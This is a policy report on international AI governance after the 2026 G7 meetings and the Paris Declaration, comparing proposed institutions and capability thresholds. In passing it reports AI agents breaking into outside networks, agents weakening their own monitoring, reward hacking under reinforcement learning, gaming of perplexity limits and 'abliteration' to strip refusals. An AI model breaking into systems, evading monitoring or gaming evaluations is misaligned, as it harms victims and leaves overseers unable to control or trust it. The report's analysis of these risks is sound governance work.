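The statement identifies a need for G7 members to coordinate how they recognise risks and incidents and share information about them. The ministers preferred to use existing work for this, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. They named the International Network of testing institutes, three standards organisations, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. 春夏冬 thinks this suits Japan, which can bring in a framework it already helps to run. A new institution would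 have started a contest over who designs and leads it.

Only the French presidency is recorded as holding that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so their opportunities and risks are "inherently global", perhaps because not every member was willing to endorse this view. Three weeks later, the Paris Declaration opens with the same idea, in nearly the same words, as the shared position of all its signatories.

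### Four channels and a possible high-level group

A footnote to the chair's statement lists four existing G7 channels. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt discovers an AI agent moving through its payment system, and the agent belongs to a developer in California. Each channel would have a reason to be involved:

- The Digital and Technology Working Group covers AI policy, so its officials are the likeliest to know the developer.
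- The Cybersecurity Working Group consists of national cybersecurity agencies and centres, which could analyse the break-in.
- The Cyber Expert Group, whose members work for financial authorities, could warn other banks.
- The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, named after the site of Japan's 2016 summit, belongs to the foreign affairs track. Its diplomats would matter most if the agent turned out to be working for another state.

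These groups can easily work on the same problem separately. In its October 2025 statement, for example, the Cyber Expert Group encouraged governments to work with companies and academics on the cybersecurity risks of AI (HM Treasury, 2025). That arrangement does not ensure that a warning to central banks reaches the officials who deal with the developer.

The ministers therefore considered several ways to improve coordination, including a dedicated high-level group that would link the relevant tracks. This group could be particularly useful if a serious frontier AI problem developed quickly and affected several policy areas at once. The statement records only that members "were able to consider" the group, and 春夏冬 stresses that they have not decided to create it.

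A high-level group would be most useful in the first hours of an incident. In the Frankfurt case, German officials would know whom to call, and one meeting could decide who contacts the developer and who warns the banks. The group would need a duty officer or a small staff to do this reliably, because the G7 has no secretariat to keep contact lists current or follow up on decisions. It would also have no power over the developer, since only the American authorities could order a company in California to shut down its agent.

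The listed channels also match the risks poorly. Three of the four are cyber groups, and none specialises in chemical or biological weapons, although the statement mentions both. The G7 has experience in that field through the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which leaders of what was then the G8 launched at Kananaskis in 2002. If ministers set up a high-level group, adding officials from that partnership would be an obvious improvement, since a cybersecurity agency is poorly placed to judge whether a model has given someone useful advice on growing a virus.

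### What the Paris Declaration promises

Macron held the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty participants attended in Paris and online. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" the participants, which was an exaggeration because the United States did not sign.

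The declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mixes firm promises with much weaker language, and the table separates the two. Even the firm promises are political, and nobody can enforce them in court.

| Subject | Firm wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Everyone is "committed to establishing" a common framework and will publish non-sensitive findings | They "recognize the role" that existing networks can play |
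| Responsibility | Everyone will "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage |
| Developers' own safeguards | They will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build shutdown mechanisms | They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and "acknowledge the risk" of removed safeguards |
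| Incidents and alerts | Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Everyone sees value in better reporting and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

#### Common evaluation

The signatories' first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular focus on cyber and CBRN misuse and on loss of control. CBRN includes nuclear risks, which the G7 ministers had left out twice that year. The signatories set no deadline and did not say who would draft the framework.

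Their promise to publish evaluation findings "in a standardized format" is more specific and could be very useful. Suppose one developer reports that its model solves a difficult virology problem in 20 per cent of attempts, and another reports 89 per cent. The second model looks far more dangerous. But if the second developer counted a success whenever the model solved the problem at least once in ten tries, the two could be equally capable. With a 20 per cent chance on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

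1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89.

A standard format would require both companies to state how many attempts they allowed. The Hiroshima reports seldom contain test scores, so even a few comparable figures would be an improvement.

The promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, however, and the signatories did not define the term or name anyone to decide what is sensitive. A company would have good reason to withhold the details of a biological test, but it could also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The signatories also plan to create a shared public repository that "could" include testing protocols and stress-test results, but they did not specify its minimum contents.

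#### Responsibility and shutdown

The strongest-sounding promise in the declaration is to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Its practical effect depends on which standards exist. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on frontier developers. Britain, Canada and Japan have no equivalent law, so the promise may add very little there until their governments set or recognise standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign.

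Developers' promise on outside testing is much more heavily qualified than the general one. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives the British institute early access can continue to do so, but one that gives nobody access could argue that this is its existing practice.

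Developers made a clearer commitment on shutdown, promising to build mechanisms to stop, pause or restrict the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The commitment covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which the Call for Control's demand for testing before release did not cover. If a company runs an agent on its own servers, shutting it down there should stop it even during an attack on someone else's network.

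Developers agreed to have shutdown mechanisms but not on when to use them, and Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. A shutdown also depends on someone noticing the problem, which may not happen, since OpenAI has disclosed cases of agents weakening their own monitoring. The commitment covers only operations within developers' control, so it cannot apply to open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

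The signatories addressed open weights in a separate passage. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing or bypassing safeguards, "including abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. The passage does not commit the signatories to anything, but it describes the problem more directly than the G7 ministers did in Montréal or Paris. Two of the companies that signed it, Mistral and Hugging Face, publish or host open-weight models.

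On liability, governments only recognised that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. A victim of a break-in by an AI agent would still have to work out which company to sue and in which country.

#### Incident reporting and alerts

The third part of the declaration opens with a firm statement that the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They describe rapid alert systems as essential but do not set one up. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in exploring a cooperation mechanism but leave its scope open.

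Even if OpenAI's agent had broken into the Australian health portal after 9 November, the declaration would not have given the company a clear duty to tell Australia. It sets no deadline for reporting, names no office to report to, and does not specify whether a developer should report to its own government, the victim's, or both. Australia also had not signed it. The declaration could still make a warning more likely if the signatories later agree on what counts as a serious incident, because two companies can currently disagree on whether the same event needs to be reported.

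The firmest promise in this part is that governments will provide "secure and confidential channels" for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. An engineer at Mistral could use a French channel and expect French law to apply. An engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco might be able to send the same warning to the British or Canadian government, but neither could do much if OpenAI then fired the engineer, who would have to rely on American law, including California's whistleblower protections.

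#### A word missing from the Canadian version

In an introductory passage, the signatories list areas in which they want quick results. The Dutch version and the French one published by the Élysée both include "verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The difference may reflect successive drafts, but the word matters because verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether the developer has kept its promises. The declaration creates no body to do that.

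### Who signed, and who stayed out

The list published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has nine states and nine companies:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, together with Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain.

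The lists changed within a day or so. Canada's list has only six states, without Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain. It has ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Canada also names four supporting organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory, LawZero. The declaration remained open to new endorsements.

Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU are on neither list. September's Call for Control also divided the G7, but into different groups.

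| G7 participant | On the Call for Control's first list, 21 September | On the Dutch list of Paris signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Germany, EU | Yes | No |
| Italy, United States | No | No |

Only Canada appears on both. Neither Stanciuc nor Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports a reason from any government that stayed out. The United States' absence fits its repeated rejection of global AI governance, although the Paris text leaves oversight to national authorities. Germany's absence is harder to explain because Chancellor Merz had already backed mandatory testing and a possible international body, both of which go further than anything in the Paris text. The European Commission may have found it awkward to sign beside OpenAI and Anthropic while its AI Office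 was questioning them about escaped agents, but these accounts don't report it saying so.

The most important developers missing from the lists are Google and Meta, and neither report gives their reasons. xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers are also missing. Macron seems to have built his group of companies largely from the guests at Évian. The Associated Press had named nine companies whose leaders were due at the summit lunch, and all except Google DeepMind are on Canada's list.

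The number of companies also makes the group look stronger than it is. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with AI-generated presenters, so promises aimed at "developers of frontier models" may hardly affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic matter far more, since their models and agents were involved in most of the incidents that led to the meeting.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. Scott finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States and China. The Seoul commitments partly support this scepticism, since Mistral and several other signatories had not published their promised frameworks by late 2025. But most had, so a voluntary promise can change what companies do when outsiders can easily see whether they have kept it. The promise to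 publish evaluation findings therefore has the best chance of success. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a company has a working shutdown mechanism.

### The foreign ministers' declaration

G7 foreign ministers also met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Unlike Macron's group, they represented all seven members and the EU, and they agreed on a text, the FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). They condemned China for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and "dual-use components" for the war in Ukraine, using "dual-use" in its older, export-control sense. The United States joined this criticism, so it was willing to agree on shared wording about technology that helps an adversary's army.

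On non-proliferation, the ministers declared that Iran must never develop or acquire a nuclear weapon, and urged it to resume full cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency to restore transparency about its nuclear programme. The passages on Ukraine and Iran do not mention AI. But the demand to Iran relies on an agency with inspectors, to which governments can turn when they distrust a country, and the Paris Declaration offers no equivalent for AI.

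### From France's presidency to America's

Several governments continued the discussion elsewhere that autumn. Japan and France put AI security on the agenda of a bilateral policy dialogue in Tokyo on 5 November, their first in almost two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The diary published beside the Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026) lists Macron as attending an informal European Council on AI in Dublin in mid-November. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes China and India, so agreement there would matter more than in the G7, but would probably be much harder to reach.

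The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and will choose its themes. A French chair's statement does not oblige the United States to create or even discuss the high-level group. The American record in 2026 is mixed. The administration rejected global governance at the UN, kept its own framework for frontier models private and stayed out of the Paris Declaration. But it also discussed access with its allies at Évian, took part in the October meeting and sent its treasury secretary to Macron's meeting.

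The US government might accept a small group of officials from like-minded countries more readily than most alternatives. The group would need no treaty, and the October statement already assumes that developers cooperate voluntarily. It would also resemble the American-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis favoured at Évian. Other members might worry that under an American chair the group would mainly pass on decisions already made in Washington, as happened with Anthropic's models in June.

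The cryptography disclosure of 5 December was much like the kind of event for which the ministers had considered a high-level group. Weaknesses in widely used encryption concern digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, central banks and diplomats. The only government Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted was that of the United States. The group would have given the other six members one place to ask which of their systems were at risk, although the United States could still have declined to tell them.

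## Proposals for new institutions

Anthropic and OpenAI had no international body to notify when they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and a hospital attacked by a foreign AI agent has no such body to call. Governments, company heads and researchers have proposed at least six institutions that could help. Most exist only in speeches and papers, and few could compel developers to act.

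A single case makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. A gang in Brazil downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to break into hospitals in Kenya and lock their patient records. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 800 gigabytes, so the gang needs only one rented server with eight H200 chips. Under present rules, the company probably had no duty to test the model for this danger, and nobody in the United States has a clear duty to warn Kenya.

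### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a body for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which looks for dangers to the world's financial system and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. He made the comparison at the Évian lunch in June, according to an OpenAI executive cited by Hemmadi (2026) in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts on 22 September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release.

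Solomon told reporters on 3 December that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). At that point, Canada was still arguing for the board and had not announced its members or a starting date.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is not based on a treaty. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created its forerunner in 1999, and the G20 gave it a broader mandate in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", and its plenary decides by consensus. China and Russia are both members.

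The Financial Stability Board gets results mainly because the people who agree on a policy can usually carry it out at home. Its plenary includes central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers. One committee looks for weaknesses in the financial system, a second works out a response, and the plenary adopts it. In 2015, the members agreed that the largest banks must hold a minimum amount of shares and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails. National regulators then wrote this into their own rules.

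A third committee of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) checks whether members have done what they promised. Members agree to periodic peer reviews, and the FSB publishes progress reports and sends them to the G20. *About the FSB* calls this method "moral suasion and peer pressure". A finance ministry that falls behind has to explain why to colleagues whose cooperation it will need in the next crisis.

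The FSB can also collect information quickly. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the FSB was already asking members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model so that it could share what they knew with other regulators and central banks.

Peer pressure has limits, however. The Financial Stability Board (2025) acknowledged that a review of 15 years of reforms found members had not achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation". Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025) adds that members had still not fully implemented Basel III, the bank capital rules drawn up after the 2008 crisis. Central bankers have fallen this far short despite working together for decades, so AI officials would probably do worse at first.

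A more serious difficulty is that banking regulators already had legal power over banks when they joined the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whereas the EU is the only G7 participant with comparable powers over frontier developers. *Work of the FSB* stresses that members who agree on policies "have the authority to carry them out". If Britain, Canada and Japan sent officials who could not require a company to test a model, an AI board could agree on standards that those officials had no power to apply.

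Solomon's board would also evaluate AI models before release, whereas the FSB coordinates bank supervisors and does not inspect a bank's new products before launch. These evaluations would require technical staff, secure computers and early access to the models, so the board would have to build its own laboratory or rely on institutes such as Britain's.

If the American company had given the board access, its testers might have noticed that the model was good at breaking into networks. They could have recommended a delay, but the US government has no ordinary procedure for stopping a company from publishing weights. The board would probably be more useful after the first attack. If it had the same members as the FSB, Brazilian officials would take part in its discussions. Kenya is not a member and would have to get information through something like the FSB's regional groups, which reach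 about 70 jurisdictions outside the membership.

### A standards body led by the United States

At Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted American leadership, and asked for a shared framework for access to the most powerful models, coordinated limits on chip exports to China, and joint action on cyberattacks and bioterrorism (Quartz, 2026).

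Sam Altman's proposed forum was less tied to one country. It would set testing standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give governments a place to cooperate. Axios' *New global order* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI is an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States". Under either version, other governments would help write the standards, but only American law could force the largest developers to follow them.

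None of the three men described a penalty for ignoring the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges G7 leaders to accept the idea, but to include governments and civil society in writing the standards and to make them enforceable. Otherwise, it argues, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The commentary focuses more on competition than on weapons or cyberattacks. It calls for standards on access to computing power and audits of how companies treat smaller developers, but the same enforcement could apply to safety tests.

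Brookings offers two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The G7 created the FATF in 1989. Its members examine each other's laws against money laundering, and it publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat transactions with those countries as risky, which makes trade slower and more expensive. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, although Brookings credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. The Basel III rules followed that crisis, and national regulators enforce them unevenly, as the FSB's review shows.

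An AI body could borrow the FATF's method by judging countries instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whether a country supervises its AI developers properly. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries AI chips. This resembles civil aviation, where a UN agency audits national regulators and the United States can bar airlines from adding American routes if their country fails US checks. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a regime like aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

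Hassabis's proposal would apply directly to the company in the hospital case, because the company is American. An enforceable standard could have required it to test its model for hacking ability and keep the weights private if the results were dangerous. The standard would have much less effect on a Chinese developer, because trade penalties work on companies that want to sell something, and the Brazilian gang paid nothing for its copy.

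No government adopted the proposal at Évian, though it may suit Washington better than a body run by the UN.

### An inspection agency with a treaty

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new body would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release their models. A few weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he favoured such an agency but that only governments could create it.

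Guterres's latest appeal, made at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, is less specific. He asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. Governments do not appear to have begun any treaty negotiations.

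An AI treaty would matter as much as an AI agency. Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, but most of them had no general duty to let it inspect all their nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under a similar AI treaty, countries might accept inspections in return for access to computing power or advanced models.

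Under the nuclear system, a government declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and sample it, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. If something is missing and the government cannot explain it, the agency's board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

#### What inspectors could count

The nearest equivalent to uranium is the AI chip, because a large training run needs thousands of them in one place or in a few linked sites. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate the most computation it could have performed:

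operations = chips × operations per second × share of full speed × seconds.

A site with 25,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds (about 116 days). Electricity use gives a second check. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 35 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator.

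Counting chips does not show what they are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The company would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots match. They would not need to examine every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre were working on a secret run and inspectors picked 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

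1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Governments then agreed on a further protocol that gives the agency wider access in the countries that accept it. For AI, inspectors would need chipmakers' sales records as well as companies' own declarations to look for chips that are unaccounted for.

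Inspectors could also repeat a company's safety tests, check who can copy the weights, read incident logs and interview staff. These checks might be more useful than chip counts for assessing dual-use risk, because they cover what the model can do and how well the company guards it.

#### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The biggest difference between safeguarding nuclear material and safeguarding AI models is that models can be copied. Careful accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the material is missing, but someone who steals a model leaves the original file intact. An inspector taking inventory could therefore confirm that a company has its weights without learning whether someone else has them too. Inspectors can still guard against theft by checking security.

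Private ownership is a more manageable problem for inspection. Governments developed the first nuclear weapons and controlled the material from the start, whereas private companies build frontier models and treat the details as trade secrets, so a government may not know enough to declare what its companies have. But the IAEA already inspects privately run nuclear power stations, and chemical weapons inspectors visit private factories. The agency would need strict confidentiality rules, because companies would have good reason to fear leaks to competitors.

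There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of AI. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses thresholds of about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. These thresholds are based on physics and change very little. How dangerous an AI model is depends on its tools, its user's skill and how well the target is defended. A model capable enough to threaten a Kenyan hospital might be harmless to a large bank, and next year's methods may produce an equally capable model with far less computation.

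An AI inspectorate would face the same political problem as the nuclear one, perhaps in a worse form. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and does not oblige them to accept the inspections it requires of other members. The United States and China would have the strongest position in AI because most frontier models are made there, and a treaty that exempted them would leave almost everything important uninspected.

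An inspectorate that both countries had joined might have helped the Kenyan hospitals before the model was released. Inspectors could have confirmed that the American company ran the required tests and acted on the results. After the model was released, they would have had little left to inspect, because nobody can realistically search for individual servers in Brazil.

### A body to govern computing power

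Some proposals concentrate on chips instead of general inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used to train AI models. The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking chips and verifying how companies use them. It would also stop research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

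Such a body could enforce its rules more easily because so few companies manufacture the chips. It could register chips at the factory and withhold new ones from anyone who broke the rules. Membership could start with the few countries where those companies operate, provided that China also agreed to register the chips it makes.

But governments and companies want to control computing power for conflicting reasons. Amodei asked the G7 to coordinate limits on exports to China, while Scher and colleagues need China to help lead the coalition. If the Chinese government expected the register to help Washington find and cut off China's sources of supply, it would have no reason to fill it in honestly.

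Poorer countries have asked for access to computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and charities jointly provide a basic level of it through shared regional pools of chips. A body that managed these pools would distribute computing power as well as restrict it, which could give developing countries a reason to join. The operator of a pool could also refuse to run a model for someone who was attacking hospitals.

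The hospital case shows the main weakness of chip controls. The body would have noticed the training run only if the body's limit had been below 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a limit that low would also catch many harmless models. The body would almost certainly miss the attack, because eight H200 chips have a total processing performance of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the level at which the American remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to apply. A body that watched every group of eight chips would have to monitor universities, hospitals and small companies worldwide.

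### Joint research by allied states

European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because few of them could afford to build large particle accelerators alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" make a similar argument about training frontier models. The European Commission used the comparison in February 2025, when it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. The fund is meant to help European scientists and companies build models, and safety work is only one possible use.

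Canada is trying a looser form of cooperation. In its June 2026 AI strategy, it promises to work more closely with trusted allies on research, talent, computing power and procurement, partly through a newly formed Sovereign Technology Alliance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It says it has already signed 12 partnerships. The stated aims are mostly economic, such as attracting investment and opening markets for Canadian companies, though the government also promises to expand the Canadian testing institute.

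Some safety specialists want middle powers to go further and shape safety rules together. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a private meeting in Ottawa where policy writers, advisers and campaigners argued for such a coalition, perhaps under Canadian leadership. It could give Canada, Japan and the Netherlands more influence with American developers than each has separately, but it would have no authority over those companies.

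A joint laboratory could help with dual-use risk in ways that a regulator cannot. It could give scientists full access to a powerful model, including its internal workings, without asking a company's permission. It could also develop tests and defensive tools and share them for free. Its members would decide when to release its own models, so they could keep a dangerous one private. But a laboratory that trained frontier models would add to the competition to build them and create another set of weights for spies to steal. A laboratory limited to testing and defence would avoid much of that risk, but it would have less influence over how others build AI.

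This may be the most practical design on offer for the hospitals in Kenya, although it would not stop the American company from publishing. If the laboratory used capable models to find and repair flaws in widely used hospital software, and shared the repairs with hospitals everywhere, the gang would have fewer flaws to exploit. The benefit depends on whether the allies share their tools outside the alliance and whether the hospitals have staff to install the repairs.

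### China's world AI organisation

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Chinese officials suggested the city as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, saying the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". China has emphasised cooperation, compatible rules and help for developing countries. As Chinese leaders presented it in 2025, the organisation would have no inspectors and no power to penalise developers.

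China's organisation appeals to developing countries because China invited them to join from the start, while the G7 consults them as guests, and because China offers open models that they can run without an American company's permission. A country such as Kenya could reasonably want to belong to both this organisation and a Western one.

Western governments have reasons to be wary. China would host the organisation and probably have great influence over its staff and agenda, much as the United States would over Hassabis's standards body. China's commitments also remain vague. Carney met Xi on 17 November 2026, and the Canadian government's summary records an agreement to strengthen cooperation. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the summary names no mechanism or timetable. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Carney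 called on governments to coordinate their oversight of AI.

If Brazil and Kenya both joined China's organisation, it could connect their officials and send technical help. It would have no power over the American company unless the United States also joined, which seems very unlikely. The organisation would matter much more if the developer were Chinese, because it might be the only international body whose rules Beijing would apply to its own open-weight models.

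### The designs compared

The table applies six questions for finding a governance gap to each design, assuming that governments built it as its supporters describe.

| Design | Is the use covered? | Is there a duty? | Does an authority learn of the risk? | Does anyone check? | Are the states that matter inside? | Can it keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | Yes, before release | Only where members legislate | Yes, if developers give access | Yes, by evaluating models | Probably the G7; China undecided | Fairly well, since members can revise standards without a treaty |
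| US-led standards body | Depends on the standards | Only with the enforcement Brookings wants | Not specified | Audits, in the Brookings version | The US and allies, but not China | Fairly well, if companies do not block stricter standards |
| Inspection agency with a treaty | Yes, until weights are public | Yes, for states that join | Yes, at declared sites | Yes | Only if the US and China both join | Slowly, unless experts can amend the limits |
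| Body to govern computing power | Large training runs, but not small attacks | Yes, for chip owners in member states | Only about large runs | Yes | Needs the US, China and the main chipmaking countries | Poorly, unless the limit keeps falling |
| Joint research by allies | Helps defenders, restricts nobody else | No | Yes, through its own research | Only its own models, and published ones | Allies only | Well |
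| China's organisation | Not specified | None announced | Not specified | No inspectors announced | China and many developing countries; the US unlikely | Too early to judge |

The inspection agency would be the best design for setting duties and checking compliance, but it depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing that neither has offered. The stability board and joint research would be the easiest to start, because a few willing governments could begin with their existing staff. They are also the designs that would leave most decisions about the American company to the American government.

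### What should trigger action

Every design that restricts models needs a way to decide which ones are dangerous enough to restrict. Training computation is the easiest measure for inspectors to check, but the model in the hospital case falls below both main legal thresholds. Tests of particular skills measure the danger more directly, but they can go out of date quickly, as Britain's hardest simulated network did in a single generation of models.

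On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

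Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*,

perplexity = 1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity about 2.8. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

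The measure usually improves smoothly as developers use more computation, so a regulator could see a limit approaching. It needs no secret questions about viruses or hacking. It is also less likely than an ordinary test to become uninformative because the best models answer everything correctly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results. Kaplan knows the measure well because he led influential research in 2020 on how text prediction improves with scale.

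His first objection matters most for dual-use risk. Of two models that predict text equally well, one may be far better at carrying out a long attack because its developer trained it to use tools and correct its mistakes. Skill at predicting text is also only loosely linked to human-level ability at other tasks. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models had overtaken people at prediction, years before models could do most skilled office work.

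A developer could easily game a limit, at least against a careless tester, by submitting a version of its model that spreads half of its probability thinly over all possible tokens. In the example above, the four probabilities would fall by about half and the perplexity would double to about 5.7. The most likely token would be the same every time, so the model could still give the same answers. Inspectors with access to the original weights could detect this, but a company reporting its own score could hide it.

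Kaplan argues that a government cap on text prediction could encourage companies to hold that part of their models constant and spend their money on reinforcement learning, which the cap would not measure. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's skill at hacking. It can also teach the model to satisfy whoever grades it without doing what people wanted, so the cap might make models harder to trust.

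Perplexity could still be useful as an early warning. A regulator might use training computation to decide which models to examine, a sudden improvement in perplexity to decide which to examine sooner, and tests of cyber and biological skills to decide what to do. In the hospital case, only the tests would have been likely to raise an alarm, and they would have had to be run before publication, with a consequence agreed in advance.

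### Objections and replies

*The companies would write their own rules.* Hassabis, Amodei and Altman run companies that would have to follow the standards they proposed. Large developers can afford long tests and legal advice, so demanding rules could protect them from smaller competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the body that regulates it, and Brookings describes the Évian proposal as "obviously self-serving". (Google and Meta are among Brookings' donors, though its demands are stricter than anything the executives offered.)

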